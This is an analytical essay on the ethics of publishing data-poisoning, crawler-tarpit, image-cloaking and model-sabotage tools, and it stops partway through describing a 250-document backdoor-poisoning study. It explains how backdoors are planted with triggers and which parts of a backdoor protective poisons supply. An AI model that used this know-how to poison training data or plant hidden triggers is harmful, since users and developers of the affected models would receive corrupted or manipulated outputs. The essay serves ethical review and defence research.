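# Dual-use decisions in publishing tools that sabotage AI training

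## What training-sabotage tools do and why publishing them is disputed

Training-sabotage tools are programs and methods that interfere with the making of an AI model. Some spoil the data a model learns from, or hinder the software that collects it. Others alter a finished model, or its answers, so that outsiders cannot easily retrain or copy it. Artists, programmers and website owners use these tools against companies that take their work without permission, and AI developers use them against people who try to copy or misuse their models. Publishing them is disputed because a paper that helps an illustrator protect their work can also help an attacker, who can use many of the same techniques to plant hidden behaviour in a model that other people rely on.

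### From web page to model

Training uses data to set a model's behaviour. For a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, it begins with a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and stores the pages it reaches. Developers may run their own crawlers or start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Data curation then filters and cleans the crawled material to produce a training corpus. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), software usually extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality (such as whether most words contain a letter) and then removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines also use a trained classifier to score the remaining text. In the three public text pipelines that Zhang and colleagues reproduced, at most 15.3% of raw crawled pages survived, partly because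 most of the raw pages were not in English.

The developer then pretrains the model on this very large general corpus, usually by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody reads a corpus of that size, but the developer next fine-tunes the model on a much smaller one, such as example answers that people have written or ranked. Finally, the developer either publishes the weights, which anyone can fine-tune again, or keeps them and sells access to the model's answers. Different organisations often handle different steps, so a fault introduced early can end up in products whose makers never saw the original data.

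Data curation is the obvious stage at which to catch such a fault, but public pipelines mostly check form. Zhang and colleagues collected deliberately faulty code from a server that feeds it to crawlers, and a manual check found errors in 66.5% of the code documents they sampled. A public code-curation pipeline passed 93.6% of the server's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the server's prose passed, depending on the pipeline, and no pipeline rejected prose for being false. The researchers trained no model on this material and could not test AI companies' private filters, so their figures show that bad data can pass public filters but not how much damage it does.

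### Where each kind of tool acts

A crawler tarpit acts first, feeding an unwanted crawler an endless supply of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues sent a test crawler into a tarpit on their own machine and into an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links. The crawler exhausted the ordinary site after 395 requests, but it still had 5,053 tarpit addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A tarpit therefore uses up the crawler owner's time and bandwidth whether or not its pages ever reach a model. Few pages from two such tools would, since at most 6.7% survived any of the text pipelines. Far more pages from a third design survived because of their format.

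A poisoning service also deals with crawlers, but its target is the model later trained on what they collect. It is a running server that supplies plausible but wrong text or code for websites to pass on to crawlers. The website owner only forwards the request, while the operator of the service decides what the crawler gets and can change it at any moment. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one such service, Poison Fountain, has the stated aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

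Artists cloak an image before a crawler collects it, using a program that makes small changes, hard for people to see, meant to stop a model from learning the image's style or content. Mihai's *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI* describes a mild and an aggressive version; the standard examples are the University of Chicago tools Glaze and Nightshade, respectively. The mild version makes a picture register with the model as being in a different style. The aggressive version can, for example, make a picture of a flower register as a car while it is still captioned "flower", and a model that trains on enough such pictures learns a false link between word and image.

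That aggressive cloak is a form of data poisoning, which means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves worse or differently. Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's overall quality. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case from 2008, in which researchers filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that learned from these messages began to block the legitimate mail too. Poisoning can also protect data. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, imagine a company that publishes driving footage from which a model can learn almost nothing unless the user has registered and received a key that undoes the alteration.

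Backdoor poisoning is more selective. It plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, describes a chatbot equivalent in which a model answers normally about a public figure unless the question contains a meaningless string, which makes the answer insulting. Dataset owners can also use backdoors legitimately, by planting a harmless one in their data and later testing a suspect model for it. Finding it is evidence that someone trained the model on that data.

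In model sabotage, finally, the developer builds a model's weights or outputs to resist retraining or copying. Resistance to retraining matters when the weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune away a safety measure. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes models whose performance degrades sharply, or collapses, when someone fine-tunes them for harmful purposes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. In a model of one billion weights, restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as when the developer had only filtered such text out. Such claims deserve some caution. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of retraining examples or more, but the best defences that other teams had tested held for only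 several hundred steps.

Tools that resist copying target distillation, in which someone sends a "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model on the pairs (*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, 2026). The student learns most from the teacher's written-out reasoning. Antidistillation alters that reasoning so that it stays useful to a reader but trains a student badly. Early methods left gibberish and loops of repeated words, which someone copying the model could spot and discard. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) instead delete selected sentences after the teacher has finished, leave the final answer unchanged, and try to make the gaps hard to notice.

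| Tool | What it changes | Who runs it | Whom it affects | Open or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cloaking | Pixels of a picture before posting | Artists, photographers | Developers who train on the picture, licensed users included | Hidden from the eye |
| Untargeted poisoning | Examples or labels in a dataset | Data owners, attackers | Everyone who uses the model | Hidden in the data, often plain in the model's poor results |
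| Backdoor poisoning | Examples that tie a trigger to a response | Attackers, dataset owners who suspect theft | Users of the model, once the trigger appears | Hidden until then |
| Crawler tarpit | Pages that a crawler receives | Website owners | Crawler operators | Fairly open: the maze never ends |
| Poisoning service | Text or code that websites pass to crawlers | A service operator and cooperating websites | Builders of training corpora, then users of their models | The service may be public; its errors are hard to spot |
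| Model sabotage (weights) | The model before release | Its developer | Anyone who fine-tunes the model | Hidden until someone retrains it |
| Model sabotage (outputs) | Reasoning that accompanies an answer | The model's developer | Copyists, and readers of the reasoning | Crude versions show; newer ones aim not to |

### Availability and integrity

Security researchers classify attacks by the property they damage. An attack on availability wastes resources or lowers quality, so that people cannot get reliable service. An attack on integrity changes what a model says or does in a way the attacker chose. Tarpits are clearly attacks on availability, and backdoors are clearly attacks on integrity.

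Other tools are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues class poisoning services as integrity attacks because the material is false. But faulty code of every kind has no specific target, and if it worked, it would presumably make a model worse at programming in general. Vassilev and colleagues call such indiscriminate degradation an availability attack, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise reserves integrity for implanted, targeted behaviour. Mirjalili's classification has the opposite problem, because it places "topic steering" (flooding the web with pages that claim lettuce cures cancer, for example) among the non-targeted attacks, though the resulting model would repeat the falsehood the attacker chose. It is safer to judge a tool by its effect on the finished model than by its label.

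The distinction matters for publication because one kind of damage is easier to notice than the other. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures. A backdoor may leave those measures unchanged, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that typical evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions. Developers can therefore look for the cause when a model has become generally worse, but they may have no reason to look for a backdoor.

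Yet the methods are close relatives. Hartman and colleagues set out the standard formulation as a game with two moves. The poisoner commits to a set of poisoned data, P. The developer then trains the best model available on P together with clean data, C. The poisoner's problem is to find

P\* = arg max L(θ\*(P)) over all P in B, where θ\*(P) = arg min L_train(θ; P ∪ C) over all θ.

Here θ is the model's weights, L_train is its error on the training data, and L is whatever the poisoner wants to increase. B is the set of permitted alterations, usually those too slight or too ordinary-looking for a detector to catch. The solution is an untargeted poison if L is the model's error on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor if L measures how reliably the trigger produces the attacker's chosen response. Zhu and colleagues also use a single formulation for both aims and change only the objective. According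 to Hartman and colleagues, antidistillation needs two changes: the provider releases no clean reasoning, and it must plan for a student who may use any of a range of training methods. With those changes, the antidistillation problem generalises the poisoning problem.

### The terms of the dispute

Dual-use research produces results that can be used both to protect and to harm. The label does not imply that the researcher has bad motives. It also does not imply that the results should go unpublished, since a great deal of ordinary security research is dual-use.

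Marginal uplift is how much a release helps an attacker compared with their next-best option. Publishing a dangerous method may provide little uplift if working code for it is already available. A release based on a well-known idea can still help attackers a lot if it replaces weeks of skilled work with a program that anyone can run.

Full disclosure means publishing a weakness in detail to everyone at once. Its defenders argue that this informs every potential victim, including those a private warning would not have reached. It also informs attackers at the same time.

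Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, usually with a deadline so that they don't put off acting on the report indefinitely. This assumes that somebody can fix the weakness, which is less obvious for the open web than for software with one vendor.

An artist may alter drawings so that a model cannot learn to imitate them, and an attacker may alter photographs so that a model learns a trigger. Both want the altered data to survive filtering and affect the model. Filtering out the drawings would also keep a model from learning from them, but a developer who can recognise the alteration may be able to remove it and train on the drawings anyway. An artist who hopes to make unlicensed training expensive also needs the alteration to last. A paper that shows which alterations survive curation is therefore useful to both the artist and the attacker,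 and a more thorough paper is more useful to both.

People who accept this still disagree about what to do. An article in Stuff (2026) describes data poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage, comparable to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. Mihai calls it digital self-defence for artists but worries that the same techniques could corrupt medical or financial data. Researchers also disagree about release. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) published all its code and data, arguing that open study of attacks leads to better defences. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which covers poisoning that could be used to manufacture scientific fraud, kept its poisoned data off the public internet and behind a password. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) concedes that its method could help an attacker poison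 data in ways that are hard to detect, but believes that publishing does more good than harm, partly because the effect can also occur naturally. That may well be right, but neither its ethics statement nor the one in the one-poison paper estimates the marginal uplift to attackers, so a reviewer has only the researchers' confidence to go on.

A defence against data poisoning can also be the harmful use, at least from the artist's point of view. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Kapur and colleagues (2025) published a way to weaken protective poisons in images. They acknowledge how close this comes to helping people copy artists' styles, but argue that the work exposes the weaknesses of existing poisons and shows the need for research on sturdier ones.

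A researcher who has built or broken one of these tools faces the following decisions, roughly in this order. Reviewers have to judge the same decisions, usually with less information.

1. Does the protective purpose hold, and does it justify the cost to other people?
2. How much marginal uplift would the work give someone who wants to plant a backdoor?
3. How can the researcher test the tool without harming outsiders?
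4. Whom should the researcher warn before publishing an attack, and how long should they have?
5. If the work defeats a protective tool, what does the researcher owe to the people who depend on it?
6. Which artifacts (the code, data, models or scripts behind a paper) should the researcher release, and should anyone run the tool as a public service?
7. What belongs in the ethics section, the part of a paper in which authors set out who could be harmed and what they did about it?
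8. What should the researcher do after release, when other people adapt the tool, misuse it or spread its output?

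## Judging whether a protective purpose justifies the tool

Researchers who build protective tools tend to defend them with the same argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. The owner of the data did not agree to its use in training.
2. Polite refusals fail because crawlers ignore them.
3. The law is too slow to help.
4. The tool harms only those who take the data regardless.
5. Therefore the owner may use the tool, and a researcher may publish it.

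*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) makes most of this case for the image tool of the same name. The conclusion needs all four premises. Owners whose refusals worked would not need poison, and someone else's misconduct is not enough to justify a tool that harms bystanders. The evidence for the premises is uneven.

### Whether the owner refused

For *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,207 people, 96% of them artists. Most said a major concern was that companies had scraped existing work without permission or payment. One wrote that they would have no problem with AI art if companies asked and paid. Organisations already campaigning against AI art helped to recruit the respondents, so the sample probably overrepresents objectors, but only a very large bias would overturn the result.

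Website owners are more divided. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of how start-ups treat AI crawlers, cites an audit that found a rapid rise in restrictions during 2023 and 2024, and another study that found a small but growing number of sites inviting AI crawlers in. A business that wants chatbots to recommend it has good reason to let them in. A hosting company that switched on a poisoning tool for all its customers would therefore be acting against some customers' wishes.

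Code raises a further difficulty because many programmers published their work under licences that permit wide reuse, often before they knew that companies would train on it. A company may reasonably read such a licence as agreement to training, even though the programmer may reasonably say they never agreed to it. An explicit refusal, added before the tool goes into use, removes the doubt about whether the programmer agreed.

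Consent also limits whose data a person may alter. The essay in Stuff points out that people can poison data without a special tool, for instance by editing Wikipedia or joking on Reddit. But a Wikipedia article does not belong to the person who vandalises it, and human readers see the false version before any model trains on it.

### Whether crawlers ignore refusals

Website owners usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, but nothing enforces it. According to Digiday, the monitoring company TollBit found that 30% of scrapes by AI bots in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules. PPC Land (2026) reports TollBit's finding that, in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified in Europe reached pages that the site had disallowed. TollBit sells content licensing, so it has a commercial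 interest in these findings.

The European figure covers page fetchers, which load a single page when someone asks a chatbot a question, rather than training crawlers, which collect pages for a corpus. OpenAI and Perplexity say robots.txt may not apply to fetches started by a user, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. A site can refuse OpenAI's training crawler separately. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, and another in which some apparent violations came from bots using a false name.

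So the premise holds for some crawlers but looks weak for the best-known ones. Shan, Ding and colleagues partly concede this, writing that larger companies have promised to comply while smaller ones have no incentive to. A tool that acts on every visitor also harms the crawlers that comply.

Page fetchers also matter because, if a website gives one a false page, the falsehood can go straight into a user's answer without first passing through data curation or training.

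### Whether the law is too slow

Shan, Cryan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that legal action can take years and is hard to enforce internationally. In *Train in Vain* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues still describe legal enforcement as often costly, delayed or ineffective. One of their examples is the class action over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which began in 2022. By 2024, the judge had dismissed most of the claims.

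That example does not quite support the premise, because the court rejected most of the programmers' claims within two years. Slow courts can justify a stopgap, but an owner who has lost in court is left with a moral complaint. The complaint may be a good one, though a researcher who relies on it should say so and not write as if a favourable judgment were still coming.

The tools also carry legal risks. According to Stuff, people who poison data may face criminal penalties under American or British computer-misuse laws, and interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service.

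### Who bears the damage

The claim that only the taker suffers is the weakest part of the argument. Shan, Ding and colleagues themselves write that Nightshade aims to alter a model's behaviour for all its users, most of whom have never scraped a picture. The greatest concern in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* is systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. Its example is a medical assistant that gives excellent advice except about one condition. The case is hypothetical and fits a targeted attack much better than it fits a cloaked drawing.

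Smaller harms have already happened. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a group of poisoners once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary probably took the falsehood from current web pages rather than from training data. Poisoning may also harm workers. Hao (2023) raises the possibility that it would simply make more work for content moderators and for the people who clean and label training data.

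Defenders have two good replies. One is that a company is responsible for the defects if it trains on work it had no permission to use and then sells the result. The other is that the tool may deter such training. The Nightshade team wrote that the tool's goal was to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, not to break models (quoted in MediaNama, 2024). If that works, developers will avoid the pictures or pay for them, and nobody will use a damaged model.

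However, the poisoner still shares responsibility with the careless company for an error that both could foresee. Deterrence also works only on people who know about the danger. A poison that no developer has heard of does damage without deterring anyone, so anyone who justifies a poison as a deterrent has a duty to warn developers about it.

### Five questions about the tool

Reviewers cannot inspect a researcher's motives, and a sincere motive would not protect a bystander anyway. They can inspect the design:

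1. Does the tool touch only the owner's data? Altering one's own drawings is very different from altering a shared encyclopaedia, or from inviting strangers to pass on false pages. The researcher should also ask how far the effects spread once a model has learned from the altered data.
2. Can an innocent user avoid the harm? This means someone who uses the model, or the data, and had no part in taking it without permission. Such a person should be able to notice the fault and go elsewhere.
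3. Is there a warning? An owner who only wants developers to leave the data out loses little by announcing the poison. One who wants the model to fail has a reason to keep quiet. There is an honest exception, since a warning may prompt a determined copyist to clean the data and train on it after all.
4. Can authorised users get clean data? Without a clean copy, the tool also punishes the developer who asks and pays, which removes the incentive that the tool was supposed to create.
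5. Is a milder tool enough? The comparison should be with what the owner can really do. Blocking crawlers is an option for someone who runs a website, but not for an illustrator who posts on someone else's.

A proposal may still be justified despite one bad answer. Wasting a crawler's bandwidth requires much less justification than changing what a model tells millions of people.

### Glaze and Nightshade

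The two best-known image cloaks came from the same laboratory in the same year, 2023, and the five questions separate them quite sharply.

Glaze is a defence against people who fine-tune a public image model to copy one artist's style. This took as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Glaze looks for a small change to a picture's pixels that moves its features, the numbers an image model uses to represent it, towards a different art style, while keeping the visible difference within a limit. A model fine-tuned on enough of these pictures connects the artist's name with the wrong style. In the original tests, 93% of the artists surveyed rated the protection successful, and 87.2% still did when the artist had used Glaze on only a quarter of their online work.

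Glaze does well on most of the questions. The artist alters their own pictures, and the damage falls on a model that somebody fine-tuned to imitate the artist. A licensed user can ask for the originals. The milder alternative is to stop posting, but more than 95% of the artists surveyed posted their work online, largely to find customers. Of those, 53% expected to reduce or remove their online work, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. It is less clear whether Glaze still works, because later attacks have weakened both cloaks.

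A similar tool is even easier to justify. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes software that alters images to make it harder for criminals to turn them into abusive fakes. Hardly anyone could legitimately object if this made a model learn badly from a stranger's family photographs.

Nightshade attacks the base model, which others build on. It works because even an enormous dataset contains relatively few examples of any one concept. In a public collection of 600 million captioned images, Shan, Ding and colleagues found that "dog" accounted for about 0.1%, and that more than 92% of concepts each accounted for less than 0.04%. A poisoner therefore has to outweigh only the clean examples of a single concept. Mislabelled pictures could do this, but it took 500 to 1,000 of them, and a filter could easily spot them. Nightshade's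 pictures look right to a person and match their captions, but the features a model extracts from them resemble those of a different concept. Fewer than 100 were enough to control one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest model in its series.

The poisoning also affected concepts related to the target. When the attack used 100 poisoned samples, an automated classifier judged it successful for 85% of images of the target concept, 76% of images of its closest relatives, and 5% of images of remote concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" also corrupted requests for paintings by the well-known fantasy artist Michael Whelan. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts at once, a score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, compared with 0.20 for a model that produces random noise.

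These laboratory results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about the image models of 2026. Nightshade's creators also cautioned that it was unlikely to stay effective for long. But the ethical question concerns the tool as they designed it, and in that design the poison's spread to related concepts is a strength. It stops both model developers and innocent users from avoiding the poison by replacing "dog" with "big puppy". Shan, Ding and colleagues see few remedies for a model already trained on the poison, other than going back to an older version.

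Developers get only a general warning. Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days, so developers know it exists, but they cannot tell which pictures it has altered. That may deter them from scraping any art, including art whose makers would welcome scraping. But artists have no obvious milder tool. In the researchers' tests, Glaze did little better against a base model than crude mislabelling. Nightshade is therefore easiest to justify for an artist who has publicly refused scraping, does not control the site, and offers clean copies to anyone who asks. A film studio with its own servers and lawyers has a much weaker case, although Shan, Ding and colleagues also recommend the tool to studios.

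### FunPoison

FunPoison, the April 2026 method in *Train in Vain*, shows how far good design can protect innocent users. Earlier poisons for code mostly broke the programs they were supposed to protect. FunPoison inserts short fragments that run without changing the program's visible behavior. People can still compile and use the code, but a model trained on it learns the fragments too.

Xiao and colleagues sampled 100,000 Java functions, poisoned 10% of them, and fine-tuned a coding model with 1.3 billion weights on the result. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 31% of the test tasks at the first attempt. Fine-tuning on clean data raised this to 38%, while fine-tuning on the poisoned data lowered it to 20%. As a control, the researchers placed the same fragments in branches of the code that never run, again poisoning 10% of the functions. The score stayed at 38%, which suggests that the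 damage comes from mixing the fragments into working code and not from their mere presence. A model with seven billion weights scored 31% after fine-tuning on clean data and 23% after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

All 984 poisoned test programs compiled and behaved as before, though they ran slightly slower. The researchers also altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used library, and the library passed all 57,764 of its tests.

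The 20% result matters most for judging proportionality. A tool that only denied the copyist any benefit would have left the model at 31%, but FunPoison makes the model worse than it was before, and anyone who later uses it is affected too. Xiao and colleagues count a defence as effective when unauthorised training brings no meaningful gain, so by their own standard the extra damage is unnecessary. It may be unavoidable in practice, but a researcher should say whether a weaker dose would be enough.

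The technical limits are considerable. The tests cover only Java and fine-tuning, so the effect on a model pretrained from scratch is unknown. Xiao and colleagues do not claim that the poison is impossible to remove. They found that rewriting the code with GPT-4 succeeded on only 6% of samples, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much better at programming.

They answer several of the five questions in their conditions for deployment. They want owners to disclose the poisoning in the dataset's documentation or licence, publish signed records so that users can check which version they have, and give authorised users a controlled route to clean data. They advise against using poisoning by default in collaborative open-source projects, or on datasets meant for unrestricted training. They use the word "defensive" only where poisoning is used against unauthorised training, which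 is more careful than the usual practice of applying the word to the whole method.

The warning can become separated from the code. A programmer may legally copy one function into another project without the notice, and someone else may then include that project in a training set in good faith. The advice to keep FunPoison out of open-source projects deals with much of this problem, but it also excludes a large share of the programmers whose work companies have scraped.

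### Nonsense, facts and plain blocking

Crawler tarpits raise the same questions in a milder form, since they mainly waste the time of whoever runs the crawler. Nepenthes and Iocaine, two free tarpits, fill their mazes with generated nonsense. AI Labyrinth, which the internet company Cloudflare offers its customers, serves accurate material instead.

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a maze for bots that appear to be crawling without permission. When the company detects one, it adds hidden links to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. These pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because the company did not want to add to misinformation on the internet. Human visitors do not see the links, verified crawlers never receive them, and instructions on the linked pages keep those pages out of search results. The maze also identifies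 bots, because a person is very unlikely to follow four links into irrelevant text.

This is a careful answer to the question about innocent users, because if some of the pages end up in a training corpus, a model learns a little more general science. However, Cloudflare doesn't report checking the generated text for accuracy, and language models make mistakes. Cloudflare also gives trapped crawlers no warning, because in its experience bot operators change tactics when they notice a block.

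Nonsense pages are much less dangerous than plausible falsehoods, which are what Poison Fountain supplies. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggested that public filters discard most tarpit pages, and a reader who finds one can see at once that something is wrong. The greater risk with a nonsense maze is that it may trap the wrong visitor, such as an archive or a search engine that the site depends on. The owner can reduce that risk by putting the maze in a part of the site that robots.txt forbids, which gives all crawlers a warning and keeps out those that obey the file.

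A website owner may not need a maze. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* describes Cloudflare settings that separately block bots that train models, bots that build search indexes and agents that act for a user. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training bots and agents on pages with advertisements if the website is new to its network. Unlike robots.txt, a block does not depend on the crawler's operator choosing to comply.

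Blocking can also harm the site that does it. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that refused AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The owner who chose to block bears that loss, whereas poisoning shifts part of the burden to strangers. A researcher who proposes a poisoning tool for websites should therefore explain why blocking would fail, not just why it is inconvenient.

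### When AI developers are the saboteurs

So far the AI developer has been taking the data. In model sabotage the developer carries out the sabotage, which changes the protective argument.

The first case is a developer who publishes a model's weights but makes them hard to retrain for harm. The developer gave the weights away, so the justification has to be preventing harm to third parties rather than preventing theft. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), an early proposal, trained a model so that adapting it to a harmful task would take more computing power, data and skill, while the model kept its intended use. The paper presented the method as a supplement to access controls and conceded that no single strategy prevents harmful use.

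That purpose is easy to accept, so the dispute is over whether the benefit justifies the side effects. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current safeguards improve a model's baseline safety but do not remove the harmful knowledge it acquired in pretraining. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that developers often test safety only on the unmodified model, which can make a safeguard seem more robust than it is. If the benefit is as modest as these findings suggest, it can justify only modest side effects.

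The safeguard can harm innocent users who retrain the model for a good purpose on material that looks bad. A team that moderates a forum, for example, may fine-tune on hate speech in order to detect it. If the model collapses, the team loses its work and may never learn why. Suppressing knowledge also burdens innocent users. Under Glarou and Jaggi's method, a hospital would need as much extra text to restore medical knowledge as a poisoner would. Developers can solve part of the problem by including a clear notice with the weights and by offering vetted users a version without the safeguard.

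A developer that protects its model's outputs against copying is in a position much closer to the artist's. Someone is collecting its work to train a rival, probably against its terms of service, and it wants the copy to fail. Its objection is somewhat ironic if it trained its own model on other people's work without asking. That does not refute its argument, but a company that relies on consent here will find it awkward to dismiss an illustrator's appeal to consent.

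Antidistillation also has a drawback that Glaze does not. A paying customer may read the model's reasoning to check a calculation or a diagnosis. If the developer has removed steps and disguised the gaps, the customer may trust reasoning that no longer supports its conclusion. Keeping the final answer intact does not help a customer who wants to check it. The developer could instead use milder options, such as withholding the reasoning, showing a summary labeled as one, or limiting how many answers a customer may collect. Researchers should compare their methods with these options as well as with older ways of corrupting the text.

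### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Some defenders accept that a poison may be illegal and may hurt bystanders, but still consider it justified. The clearest recent statement of this view is an essay in *Stuff* by three Monash University researchers, first published in *The Conversation*. It argues that if AI companies operate with state approval in ways that damage people's privacy, copyright, work or safety, data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience. It quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called such disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

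The essay invokes Rawls, but his definition of civil disobedience is hard for an anonymous poisoning tool to meet. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act against the law, usually meant to change a law or a policy. A protester acts openly because the act is an appeal to other citizens. Someone who anonymously releases a poison that works only while nobody notices it makes no such appeal. Rosa Parks, whom the essay also mentions, refused to give up her seat in front of other passengers, and the boycott that followed cost the bus company money without deceiving anyone.

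The comparison with industrial sabotage fits better, but bystanders are again affected. When hotel workers put salt in the sugar bowls, guests taste it in their coffee immediately and complain to the management, as the workers intend. Someone who gets a subtly wrong answer from a model may never find out. The essay concedes that because people trust AI systems too readily, poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

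Wilkowski (2026), who writes about technology and the humanities, doubts in *AI poisoning* that poisoning AI systems counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made rubbish online. Wilkowski recounts that in February, Google's AI summaries still included the claim that a cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. This shows how easily people can manipulate such systems. The objection is strongest against people who spread falsehoods at random, since they add to the flood, and weaker against an illustrator who cloaks their own drawings and says so.

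An older version of the idea avoids some of these problems by treating data as a means of bargaining. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reports that researchers at Northwestern University proposed that the public use its collective data as a bargaining chip, because the companies' algorithms are worthless without it. Bargaining requires a demand that the other side can meet and a way to end the pressure once it does. Workers can end a strike by going back to work, but poisoned pages stay in archives and copied datasets long after any settlement, and the people who planted them may be unable to find them all. A researcher who defends a tool as protest should therefore be able to say what would end the protest and how the owner would then withdraw the poison.

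## Estimating how much the tool would help someone plant a backdoor

Other people can misuse a tool that was built for a good purpose. A protective poison uses some of the same methods as a backdoor, so a researcher who publishes the poison may also be publishing part of what someone needs to plant a backdoor.

### What a backdoor adds to a protective poison

| What the method has to do | Protective poison | Backdoor |
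|---|---|---|
| Get into the corpus | Yes, but the owner only has to post their own work | Yes, and the attacker has to place material where a crawler will find it |
| Survive data curation | Yes | Yes |
| Change what the model learns | Yes | Yes |
| Respond to a trigger | No | Yes |
| Produce a behaviour chosen in advance | Seldom; general failure is usually enough | Yes |
| Leave the model normal otherwise | No; visible failure may even deter copying | Yes, or the developer will investigate |
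| Survive later training | Useful, though a developer who has to clean up has already paid a price | Yes |

Most protective tools help an attacker only with curation and learning. The attacker still has to make the model pass its tests and then misbehave in one particular way, which is hard, especially since the behavior has to survive the developer's fine-tuning on clean data.

A reviewer can judge a tool's marginal uplift by checking, for each part of a backdoor, whether the tool supplies it and whether attackers could already get it elsewhere. The answers are quite different for the tools discussed so far.

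Nightshade produces pictures that match their captions but still mislead a model trained on them. The general idea was not new, as *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2025) cites research from 2018 on poisoning with correctly labelled examples. Nightshade made the method more efficient and offered it as a free program that artists can run without expertise. The attack has no hidden trigger, so anyone who asks the poisoned model for a dog may get something else, and users will soon notice.

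FunPoison supplies code fragments that leave a program working, which could also help an attacker make poisoned code look ordinary. But training on these fragments only makes a model solve fewer tasks. To plant a backdoor, an attacker would still need a trigger, a behaviour for it to set off, and a way to make both last. A crawler tarpit would hardly help an attacker, because data curation discards most of its pages.

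For someone planting a backdoor, a poisoning service's route into training sets matters more than the errors it serves today, which have no particular target. Anthropic argues that getting material they control into a training set at all is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need. A service with many cooperating websites removes much of that obstacle for whoever operates it or breaks into it.

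Model sabotage that resists retraining raises a different worry, because a method that makes some property of a model survive fine-tuning could do the same for a backdoor. Only a small group could use the method, though, because it requires changing the model's weights. That group includes a developer's employees and people who publish doctored models, but not strangers who can only post text online.

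### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Alan Turing Institute and researchers at Oxford published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the best-known evidence on how much data an attacker must poison. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls it the largest study of data poisoning to date. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This study tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

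The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They followed a common rule of about 20 tokens of training data per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

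The researchers chose a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish because they could measure its effect as soon as pretraining ended. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after the model is fine-tuned for that task.

To help isolate the effect of the count, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. They gave each model 300 passages of ordinary text to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly garbled text.

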